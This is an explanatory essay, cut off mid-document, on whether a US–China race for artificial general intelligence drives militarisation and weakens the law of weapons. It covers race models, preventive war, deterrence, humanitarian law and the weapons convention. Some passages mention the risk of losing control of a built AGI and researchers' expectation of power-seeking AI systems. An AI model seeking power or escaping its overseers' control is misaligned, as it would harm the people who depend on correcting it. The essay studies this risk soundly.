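# The US–China race for artificial general intelligence and the international law of weapons

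## The rivalry, the technology and the law on weapons

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. Many politicians, company heads and scholars now describe the two countries as rivals in a race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most of the mental work people do. Many of them add that the race is leading both countries' armed forces to adopt AI. Some argue that it is also weakening the international law on weapons, the treaties and customs that limit which weapons states may use and how.

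That picture contains three separate claims:

1. The United States and China are racing each other for AGI.
2. The race drives both of them to militarise AI.
3. The race weakens the international law on weapons.

Evidence of a US–China race for AGI does not show that their armies are using AI, and evidence of military use does not show that the law on weapons has changed, though writers often run the three together. Companies in the two countries could race for AGI to win customers, without military involvement. An army could buy AI in bulk and put every purchase through a proper legal review without changing the law. A race for AGI may have sped up the military use of AI or made international talks on autonomous weapons harder, but it did not start either of them. The Pentagon set up Project Maven, which uses machine learning to pick out people and objects in drone video, in April 2017,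 years before AGI became a common subject in Washington. States began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014.

### AGI, superintelligence and "Super Intelligence"

AGI is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as a competent human. Some legal writers call it "general artificial intelligence". Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field.

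Authors differ on how capable an AI must be to count as AGI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, require it to match the most competent humans on most cognitive tasks, which is much stricter than requiring it to match a competent human. They suggest that superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above frogs. The definition of AGI determines when the race ends, or whether it already has. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimated timelines have shortened quickly since then, and a few researchers hold that AGI already exists.

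The usual reason given for a government to want AGI first is that AGI could take over AI research and improve itself in quick cycles, known as an intelligence explosion. The country that owned it might then pull so far ahead that no rival could catch up. Rendall and colleagues take this possibility seriously, but they also report the sceptics' reply that even brilliant ideas must pass through procurement and production before they change anything. Security specialists are also divided. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned by the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the research organisation RAND, considers whether AGI would upset the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive means into more hands. It also considers whether the worst danger lies in the race itself or in the period before AGI, when nobody knows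 who has which capabilities.

On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" where they used to write "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The order defines SI as whatever federal law already counted as artificial intelligence, which is a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). This definition covers even spam filters, so the new term does not mean superintelligence. Existing statutes keep their wording, and the president's science adviser must now draft a separate legal definition of SI for Congress to consider (Wiley Rein, 2026, *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super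 Intelligence" and Signals Potential Federal Legislative Changes*). Until that definition exists, an American official's promise to lead the world in Super Intelligence is a promise to lead in AI, and is not evidence of a race for anything more.

Translators render the Chinese phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng* as either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". The second term can mean no more than a chatbot that handles many kinds of task, so the same Chinese policy text can look like a bid for AGI in one translation and like ordinary industrial policy in another.

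### The AI that armed forces already use

Most military AI is narrow AI, which works only within a specific domain. It can recognise vehicles in satellite pictures, predict when an engine will fail, or steer a drone after the enemy has jammed its radio link.

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition. This one includes guns that warships have carried for decades, which in automatic mode track and shoot down incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. Newer examples include drones that circle over an area and dive at a target that matches a stored pattern.

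A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or actions to a human, who formally decides. Project Maven is an example. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve each of several hundred suggestions holds the same legal position as one who has an hour for each, but cannot examine them as carefully.

None of this requires AGI, and much of the research on AI and war concerns such systems. Rendall and colleagues observe that scholars of international relations have concentrated overwhelmingly on narrow AI. Findings about drones or targeting software therefore show that armed forces want AI, but they give little evidence of whether the pursuit of AGI is the reason.

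The separation is not perfect, because the general-purpose models that companies build on the way to AGI also have military buyers. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises a June 2026 memorandum in which Trump ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt the best commercial and open-source technology for their missions. A model that a company trained to write software can end up sorting intelligence reports. Such reuse is the most direct way a commercial race could contribute to a military one.

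### Arms races and militarisation

Militarisation is the movement of AI funding, people, systems and decisions into military use. It is visible in budgets, contracts, staffing and doctrine. China's military calls the kind of war this leads to "intelligentised warfare", in which AI is used throughout command, sensing and weapons.

An arms race is a narrower kind of competition, in which each rival builds up military power in response to the other. A researcher has to show that response, and rising budgets on both sides are not enough, because the two might be arming for unrelated reasons. For example, a general who orders drones after watching the war in Ukraine has militarised AI, but may not have been thinking of the other superpower.

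Many theorists explain such responses through the security dilemma, in which what one state does for its own safety makes another less safe, so both arm. This can happen even if neither wants a war, because neither can tell whether the other's new system is for defence. AI makes this harder to judge. Rendall and colleagues note that AI cannot be counted as easily as planes or missiles, and that tests of what a model can do are imprecise and often wrong.

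The phrase "race for AGI" also suggests a finish line, which a typical arms race doesn't have. Two navies can keep adding ships for decades. If the first country to reach AGI gained a lasting lead, the contest would have a winner and an end, and the pressure to hurry would be much greater. A lead of only six months would return the rivals to an ordinary arms race, though with better machines.

### The rivalry in dates

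- July 2017: China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.
- October 2022: the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train large AI models, and of the equipment for making such chips.
- November 2024: a congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.
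- July 2025: the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan under the title *Winning the Race*.
- October 2026: Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy on AI.

The plainest official call for a race came in 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), and writers on all sides cite it. Congress created the USCC in 2000 as an advisory body to report on what trade with China means for American security. All 12 commissioners approved the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and the first of its 32 recommendations concerns AGI. The commissioners asked Congress to establish and fund a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, modelled on the wartime project that built the first atomic bombs. They wanted Congress to give the executive branch authority to sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre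 companies, and money to pay for them. They also wanted it to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the "artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority in the system by which the Pentagon can move its orders to the front of a supplier's queue.

The commissioners' definition of AGI oddly combines two standards. They describe systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is a demanding version of AGI, and then add that such systems "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. The definition therefore leaves unclear which of the two Congress would have been funding a race to build.

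The recommendation shows that a bipartisan official body wanted the United States to race for AGI and to use a defence procurement power to do so. The comparison with the Manhattan Project and the DX rating tie AGI to the military before anyone has built it, so the proposal is some evidence for a link between racing and militarisation in American thinking. But the USCC's recommendations bind neither Congress nor the president, and a call to start a race is weak evidence that China is already racing.

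The Super Intelligence Force also needs careful interpretation. Trump said that it would ensure that America "continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", which under the September order means AI in general. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new...* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the members include Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, and the head of the federal personnel office. The group reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury as members, and states that the group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's responsibility for them. Intelligence and defence officials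 are prominent in the group, but it is also supposed to consult consumers and religious organisations, so it is not a weapons programme.

Four of the five entries in the timeline are American, and the Chinese one concerns AI as a whole. This partly reflects which events English-language writers choose to list, but Rendall and colleagues see a real difference. They find that the story of a race already under way has taken hold in the United States, while China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If they are right, there is so far better evidence that the United States is racing for AGI than that China is. China could still join the race if it comes to believe that one is under way.

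### The law on force and the law of war

International law treats two questions about war separately, one of which is whether a state may use force at all. The 1945 UN Charter forbids the threat or use of force against another state, except in self-defence against an armed attack or in action authorised by the Security Council. The ban would bear directly on any plan to bomb or sabotage a rival's data centres before the rival reached AGI, an option that Rendall and colleagues discuss.

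International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties may fight once a war has begun, and it binds the victim of aggression as much as the aggressor. Three of its rules apply to every attack. To illustrate them, suppose that targeting software marks a truck on a road as a mobile rocket launcher.

Distinction is the duty to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. A military objective is an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction, capture or neutralisation offers a definite military advantage at the time. A rocket launcher meets that test, but a vegetable truck of the same length does not, even if software classifies it as a launcher with high confidence.

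Proportionality applies even when the target is lawful. If the launcher stands beside a clinic, the attacker must weigh the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the concrete and direct military advantage, and must not attack if the harm would be excessive. There is no formula for comparing such different things. The commander makes a judgement on the information available at the time, and lawyers find this part of the law the hardest to imagine handing to a machine.

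The treaty requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to take precautions. They must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and tactics that spare civilians as far as possible, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. Much of the legal argument about autonomous weapons is over whether someone who switches on a weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit or when has met these requirements.

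IHL also restricts weapons themselves. It forbids weapons that cannot be aimed at a specific military objective, and weapons of a nature to cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. Separate treaties ban particular kinds, such as chemical and biological weapons. No treaty bans AI in weapons as such, so an AI-enabled weapon is lawful if it passes these two general tests and its users can obey the rules on attack.

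Those tests have to be applied before a weapon reaches the battlefield. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions of 1949, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out this weapons review itself, no international body inspects the result, and the state need not publish it. AI complicates the review because a software update can change how a weapon behaves after lawyers have approved it.

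### Treaties, custom and promises

China joined Additional Protocol I in 1983 and is bound by it. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so neither Article 36 nor the Protocol's detailed wording on attacks binds Washington as treaty law.

Customary international law narrows the difference in practice. Custom arises from what states generally do in the belief that the law requires it. It binds states even if they have not signed a treaty containing the rule, but a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming can escape it. The United States accepts distinction, proportionality and a duty to take precautions as custom, though it disputes some of the Protocol's details. It does not accept that custom requires weapons reviews. The Pentagon has still required its lawyers to review new weapons since 1974, but this is its own policy, which a later administration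 could change without breaking a treaty.

| Source of law | What it governs | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Charter (1945) | Whether a state may use force | Bound | Bound |
| Geneva Conventions (1949) | Protection of the wounded, prisoners and civilians | Party | Party |
| Additional Protocol I (1977) | Rules on attacks; weapons reviews | Party since 1983 | Signed, never ratified |
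| Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (1980) | Particular kinds of weapon | Party since 1982 | Party since 1995 |
| Customary IHL | Basic rules on attacks and weapons | Bound | Bound, but disputes some of the content |

Non-binding commitments, which rank below treaties and custom, are political promises that create no duty under international law. Joint declarations by heads of government are usually non-binding, as are most resolutions of the UN General Assembly. A majority in the Assembly can adopt a text over the objections of the most powerful states but cannot oblige them to follow it. A state that breaks a non-binding commitment may face political consequences, but no court can hold it legally responsible for the breach. States can agree on these commitments quickly, however, and custom may develop if enough states act on them for long enough in the belief that the law requires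 it.

The claim that a race "weakens" the law can therefore mean several things, each of which would show up in different evidence. A state might break a rule, withdraw from a treaty or stretch the meaning of a word such as "feasible" until the rule no longer constrains it. It might also leave existing rules alone but block new ones, or offer a promise when others want a treaty. Breaches and withdrawals damage existing law, but blocking a treaty leaves it in place while the technology advances. Whether that counts as weakening depends on whether the existing law was already adequate.

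### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

The main forum for new rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1980. The convention itself contains general provisions on scope, membership and amendment, while its protocols set the limits on weapons. A state that joins must accept at least two protocols, and the parties can add new ones as weapons change. The five current protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and unexploded munitions left after wars. China and the United States have accepted all five.

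Campaigners for a treaty on autonomous weapons often point to the protocol on blinding lasers. States adopted it in 1995, before any army used such lasers widely, which showed that the CCW can regulate a weapon early. The precedent is only partly encouraging, because a laser built to blind people is a single device with few other uses, whereas the software in an autonomous weapon is similar to software used in cars, warehouses and phones.

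Since 2017 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of diplomats and military lawyers from the member states, has met in Geneva to work on text about autonomous weapons. The group can only make proposals to the parties to the convention, who by long practice decide by consensus, so any one state can block a decision. This rule keeps the major military powers taking part, because they cannot be outvoted, but it also lets the least willing of them set the pace.

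The CCW also has no inspectors. Checking compliance was manageable for missiles because satellites could photograph them in their silos, but whether a drone needs a human's permission to fire may depend on a few lines of code that nobody can see from outside. A government can oppose a treaty on autonomous weapons because it wants the weapons or because it expects its rival to cheat undetected, and other negotiators cannot easily tell which.

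The consensus rule also makes failed texts harder to interpret as evidence, because a single government's objection is enough to block a text in Geneva. That government may be the United States or China, but it may equally be Russia or India, for reasons that have nothing to do with AGI.

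## Theories of why a race for AGI would lead states to arm

There has been no earlier race for AGI to study, so the case that such a race would lead states to arm rests largely on theory. The theorists draw on the history of nuclear weapons and on game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They write mostly about why rivals hurry and why they arm, which concerns the first two of the three claims. Few discuss the law on weapons.

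### The security dilemma

The American political scientist Robert Jervis analysed the security dilemma in a 1978 article. The dilemma is self-reinforcing because each side takes the other's defensive build-up as a sign of hostile plans and responds with one of its own. Sarah Kreps, who applies Jervis's reasoning to AGI in the Perry World House collection, sees this pattern in the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

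AI worsens the dilemma partly because outsiders can see little of the datasets, code and private computing clusters in which progress is made. Rendall and colleagues warn that two governments could therefore each believe they were the stronger and go to war expecting to win. One of them might also enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. Kreps points out that private companies add to the confusion because they work to their own timetables, and a rival may mistake a commercial decision for a government's.

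Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, notes in the same Perry World House collection that very few firms make advanced AI chips, and that large data centres need visible construction and a lot of electricity. Governments can therefore estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has, but they cannot easily tell what the rival is using it for.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe observe that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, which they also give as part of the reason arms control is rare. A cautious military planner therefore has to count a rival's new commercial data centre as a possible military asset. A country that builds up its AI industry may frighten its rival even if it buys no weapons, whereas in the nuclear age it could build power stations, cars and telephone networks without causing alarm.

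Fear of a sudden and lasting lead makes the dilemma more urgent. Rendall and colleagues cite some analysts who worry that very advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defence. Either would leave a nuclear power unable to retaliate, so its government would have a reason to arm before anyone knew whether such systems were possible.

These theories all depend on what leaders believe about AGI. A government that thinks AGI is far off, or that it will only be better office software, has no reason to respond to a rival's progress towards it.

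### A model of racing at the expense of safety

The best-known formal model of such a race predates the current rivalry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes several teams, which could be companies or countries, competing to build the first powerful AI.

Each team has a capability *c*, which it cannot change, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team can therefore improve its chance of winning only by lowering *s*, which makes a disaster more likely if it wins.

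A team receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 − *e* if another team's AI succeeds, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Capabilities are random, spread evenly between 0 and a number µ. A high µ means that skill mostly decides the race and skimping on safety gains little. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety with *n* teams is

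*s* = µ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

If two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 1 both begin with complete safety, each wins half the time. If one team cuts its safety by a percentage point, its chance of winning rises by about one point, a gain of 0.01. The cut also adds a one-point risk of disaster in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and the other team does the same. Both keep cutting until the gain from another cut equals the loss, which happens when each team's safety, *s*, is 1 / (1 × 2) = 0.5.

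The race then has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Each team can expect a payoff of 0.25, because it wins half the time and half of its wins end in disaster. If both had taken full safety precautions, each could have expected 0.5. Neither team is reckless by nature, and both would gain from an agreement that each could trust the other to keep.

Now halve the enmity to 0.5. The first one-point cut is worth only 0.005, exactly what it costs, so neither team makes it and the risk falls to zero. The formulas for better-informed teams give different figures, again for two teams and a µ of 1:

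| What each team knows | Risk of disaster at enmity 1 | Risk of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 42% |

Knowing more about capabilities raises the risk of disaster in every case here, which Armstrong and colleagues found surprising. A team that learns it is weak takes more risk, because it has little chance of winning safely. When every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but its lead limits how safe it can be. Its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster.

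More competitors usually increase the risk. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, and an enmity of 1, it rises from 50% to 80%. But when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own strength, extra teams reduce the risk by making a weak, desperate team less likely to win. The paper recommends reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects, and favouring technical approaches in which rushing gains little.

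The percentages come from made-up inputs and are not forecasts. The model is also about accidents, so no team can attack another, steal its work or arm itself during the race. It supports the idea that racing makes developers careless, but militarisation enters only through the value of *e*, the enmity between teams. If a government expects the winner to dominate it by force, a rival's success looks about as bad as a disaster and *e* approaches 1. The model excludes values above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to its rival's victory. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might come close to that attitude, as in the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

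*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a newer model with a bleaker result. It treats AGI as an investment that competing firms can make now or later, with a risk of ruin that depends on how fast they deploy it. The model contains a "suicide region", a set of conditions in which firms deploy as fast as they can even though they expect a net loss. Greater danger widens this region in the model. Holding back protects a firm very little, because it still suffers if its rival causes the catastrophe, while the prize goes only to the winner. Sharing enough of the prize in advance eliminates the region.

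A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the idea to Washington and Beijing and concludes that both will race because each fears defeat more than disaster. That conclusion holds only if the rival is already racing. If Beijing would not deploy a dangerous AGI first, American restraint would remove most of the danger, and that reason to race would disappear.

### Why a state that is falling behind might strike first

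A state that expects a rival to take the lead in AGI can respond by racing or by attacking the rival. The argument for preventive war is that a state cannot trust a promise from a rival that will soon be much stronger.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 to each, and a war would do 20 worth of damage to each. The state about to fall behind has a 50% chance of winning today, so war is worth 30 to it. After its rival acquires AGI, its chance would drop to 10%, and fighting would leave it worse off than surrender. The rival could offer to leave it 40 of the 100 permanently, which both would prefer to a war. But a rival with AGI could later break that promise without penalty. A state that foresees this may fight now for its 30. The political scientist James Fearon gave this reasoning its standard form in 1995, and scholars call it a commitment problem.

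Karl Mueller of RAND, also writing for Perry World House, considers preventive attack the path to war most closely tied to the AGI race. An attacker could target laboratories, chip factories, data centres, power lines, the models themselves and even researchers, using anything from missiles to covert sabotage. Some strategists propose threatening sabotage as a deterrent. A state that already has AGI might also attack to keep its lead. Brundage adds that AI can change a strategic situation within weeks or months, so leaders may believe they have very little time to decide.

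There are good reasons to doubt that either state would attack the other's programme. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it. An attack might not destroy the rival's programme. Both leading countries also have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine one bombing the other over what looks like harmless research. Rendall and colleagues do not rule out an attack, however, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and clear signs of an intelligence explosion could frighten a government just as badly. They also worry about Taiwan, which Beijing claims and which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

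Mueller also suggests that China may not want to stop American progress at all. It might prefer to be a "fast follower", letting American companies do the expensive early research and then putting the results to use sooner. It would then invest in spies and have little reason to bomb the laboratories it was learning from.

### The three risks of racing

Rendall and colleagues see three risks for the United States if it races to AGI. It could end up at war, it could lose the race, or it could win and then lose control of the AGI it built.

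The most direct argument linking racing to militarisation is in their account of the risk of war. They expect a race to speed up the development of military AI and the automation of warfare, and to leave leaders less time to think in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power might hand launch decisions to a machine for fear of losing its weapons in a surprise attack. The Soviet "dead hand" system, which partly automated retaliation, is a precedent. These predictions are plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

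The third risk worries them most. Building AGI without regard for safety is faster and easier than building it safely, so a race would divert time and money from research on control. It would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for American and Chinese researchers to work together. The least careful developer could then decide the outcome for everyone. In the 2023 survey they cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043.

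The view that China is not yet racing to superintelligence rests partly on what Chinese leaders say and do in public. Its proponents also do not yet see secrecy and technology controls on the scale of the nuclear arms race. The United States has itself repeatedly loosened its chip controls and allowed Nvidia's H200 chips to go to China under certain conditions. This evidence does little to rule out a hidden programme, as the view's proponents concede with the phrase "at any rate in public". But it weakens any argument that treats a Chinese race to superintelligence as a known fact.

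One proposed alternative to racing is for states to share safety research, because no state gains when a rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, for much the same reason.

### Would AGI overturn nuclear deterrence?

The preventive-war argument fails if AGI would not give its owner a decisive military advantage. Fearon, who gave the commitment problem its standard form, argues in the Perry World House collection that AGI would not give a state that advantage over a nuclear-armed opponent. A state that can destroy some of its enemy's cities does not need to match that enemy in tanks, income or computing power. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy and a population about 7% the size of America's, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard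 to invade.

To overcome nuclear deterrence, AGI would have to make possible either a first strike that destroyed every weapon the enemy could fire back or an almost perfect defence. The strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. No attacker could know its chance of success, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could rehearse in reality. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its command systems from outside networks and move its weapons at random. It could also get around a missile defence by using missiles that change course unpredictably or by smuggling bombs into the attacker's cities.

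Rendall and colleagues are less sure that anyone can set such limits on a superintelligence. They compare people who speculate about its military powers to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon anticipates this objection and answers that if one may imagine any ability, no policy makes sense, including a race to acquire such powers first. The dispute is over whether physical limits, missing information and slow factories would constrain a superintelligence as they constrain people, and there is no way to test that yet.

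If Fearon is right, states have much less motive for a preventive war, but they might still arm. The countermeasures he lists are weapons or changes to how armed forces deploy them. American missile defence, for instance, appears to have contributed to Russia's development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon accepts that efforts to restore a threatened deterrent could be costly and dangerous. He also thinks AI could matter a great deal in conventional war, where better targeting might help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. Both countries could therefore have reasons to militarise AI even if nobody won a race for AGI.

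Leaders' fears about AGI may matter more than its actual capabilities. Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision-makers believe AGI can do. A government that expected a disarming strike would be equally dangerous whether or not it was right.

### Whether a faster race would be safer

Kreps argues that the main danger is the long, uncertain period before AGI arrives, when governments guess at one another's progress. If that is correct, a quicker and more open race would be safer than a slow and secret one. Once it arrives, AGI could help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanction, and so prevent some of the misunderstandings that drive the security dilemma.

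Kreps's argument depends on moderate openness, with published test results and visible signs of how much computing power developers use. She admits that this creates a dilemma, because a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose by doing so. Fear of this gives racing states a reason to hide, so the speed she recommends is difficult to combine with the openness that makes it safe.

Brundage thinks that speed itself is the danger, and has some evidence from companies. Developers that once held back finished models for many months now give outside testers days or weeks, though he grants that better procedures explain part of the change. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind also say in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if competitors do. These are real examples of the trade of safety for speed that Armstrong and colleagues modelled. But the three organisations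 are rivals in the same market, and two are American companies based in the same city. Commercial pressure can produce this behaviour, and fear of China may have little to do with it.

Kreps and Armstrong's group seem to disagree about whether information helps because Kreps is writing about war and Armstrong's group about accidents. A government that can see its rival's progress is less likely to start a war by mistake, but a developer that can see a competitor close behind has more reason to skip a test, so the same openness could reduce one risk and increase the other.

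### The case for staying ahead

Those who favour racing usually accept that it is dangerous but think losing would be worse. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whose 2024 essays Rendall and colleagues discuss, feared that superintelligence in the wrong hands could make totalitarian rule permanent. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely and build a comfortable lead. It could then use part of that lead to work on safety at the critical moment, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

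*Racing to the Precipice* gives some support to the idea that a large lead is safer than a narrow one. It finds that when capabilities are public, the leader acts more safely as its lead grows. But this requires the leader to choose to use its lead for safety, and the rival to stay behind.

Rendall and colleagues note that the Trump administration has said it intends to pursue "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. They also object that Aschenbrenner's plan assumes China would not attack before it lost the race and would accept the terms offered afterwards. An American monopoly on superintelligence could also serve a dictator in the United States.

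The two sides differ most over what would happen if the United States slowed down. Restraint would have been a mistake if China then took the lead and used it to dominate others, but would have avoided the danger with little sacrifice if China slowed down too or had not been racing. Neither outcome follows from theory, because China's behavior depends on what its leaders want and what they think Washington is doing.

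### Arms race or innovation race?

Some scholars object to the term "arms race". Schmid, Diehl and Reuter (2025) instead describe a "geopolitical innovation race", in which states compete for technological supremacy while their companies and researchers still depend on one another. Their paper, *Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* (The Dangerous Image of the "AI Arms Race"), summarises a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union.

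In a pure arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss, each state acts as a single unit, the motive is security and the technology is a weapon. The strategy papers fit this description poorly. They refer to shared gains as well as winning, describe networks of firms, ministries and universities, and list growth and prestige as goals alongside security. They do mention weapons, including AI-driven "killer bees" in one Chinese document, but all three governments mostly treat AI as a key technology for the whole economy. An essay from Cambridge University's Bennett School (2026) likewise compares AI with electricity and telecommunications, which had military uses without being weapons.

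This counts against the assumption that AI competition is military from the start, but it does not show that cooperation is prevailing. PEASEC's *Arms Race or Innovation Race?*, a notice from the Darmstadt research group that led the study, says that states have opportunities to cooperate across borders but rarely use them. The policy papers cited in the German summary date from 2017 to 2021, before AGI became a public aim in Washington. Governments also do not publish their most sensitive military plans. Schmid and colleagues note that the American state and industry have drawn closer since 2025.

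*The geopolitics of AI-driven arms races* (2025), a forum by military specialists in the journal *Geopolitics*, argues that there are several overlapping arms races, in nuclear deterrence, cyber warfare and air warfare, rather than a single AI arms race, and that AI intensifies each of them. On this view, the United States and China would be militarising AI because they were already military rivals. AGI might speed this up but would not cause it.

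### The race as an argument against regulation

Talk of a race can also serve domestic aims, such as opposing regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) examines the argument that a country must give up safety rules to win, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on AI regulation by US states, after supporters had warned that America would otherwise lose to China, but the ban never became law. At a summit in Paris that February, Vice President JD Vance warned that too much regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". OpenAI told the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030".

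Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, accepts that AI matters for national security but questions whether deregulation would improve that security. It would do so only if a lead gained by moving fast lasted, rules seriously slowed innovation, and the extra speed improved security more than the lack of rules harmed it. He rejects all three premises. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a lead gained by sacrificing safety may not last. Clear rules can attract investment by reducing uncertainty. And without oversight, dangerous abilities such as help with biological weapons spread to everyone, including the country's enemies.

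The shrinking gap is good evidence that leads in published models have been short. It is weaker evidence that a lead in AGI would be short, because an intelligence explosion would make a small lead grow. Supporters of racing can also read these figures as a reason to hurry.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University goes further and doubts that there is a two-sided race at all. Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance through superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also draw on *When the Chips Are Down*, a 2026 paper by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim about technology companies as power brokers in the US–China "AI race". Rendall and colleagues report that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry, and compare it with earlier exaggerations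 of foreign threats by groups that had inside knowledge and something to gain. Some of the people involved probably believe what they are saying.

A warning can be true even if a company profits from it. A chip-maker, for example, may gain from fear of China while China really is catching up. The critique is most useful as a caution about sources, because American speeches about a Chinese race for AGI are poor evidence of what China intends.

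Talk of a race could damage international rules too. Abiri writes that competitive thinking has reduced international coordination on AI to "toothless declarations of principle". A government that fears domestic safety rules will slow it down has a similar reason to refuse a treaty on autonomous weapons. But Abiri is writing mainly about civilian regulation, and an army can remain bound by humanitarian law while its country's AI companies operate under few rules.

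### Applying the theories to Washington and Beijing

Each of these arguments applies only to certain kinds of states, and theory alone cannot show whether the United States and China are among them. The models assume that whoever runs the race also decides how much safety to give up. In the United States, companies make most of those safety decisions, while the government decides which weapons to buy. Mueller describes China's AI industry as more centrally controlled, but it also has competing firms. A two-player model therefore leaves out much of the competition that sets the pace of the race.

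No one knows the level of enmity either. In the worked example, halving it cut the risk of disaster from 50% to zero. Two American officials could use the same equation and reach opposite policies if one thinks a Chinese victory would end democracy and the other thinks the United States would lose some export markets. The right figure also depends on what the winner would do with AGI, which the winner may not know yet.

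## What earlier arms races did to the law

Rivals in earlier arms races sometimes abandoned legal limits on weapons and sometimes created them, but agreements are uncommon. Vaynman, in *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. Her count includes terms that victors imposed on defeated states, such as those in the Treaty of Versailles, so the number that rivals made by choice is lower.

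### Why rivals seldom agree to limit weapons

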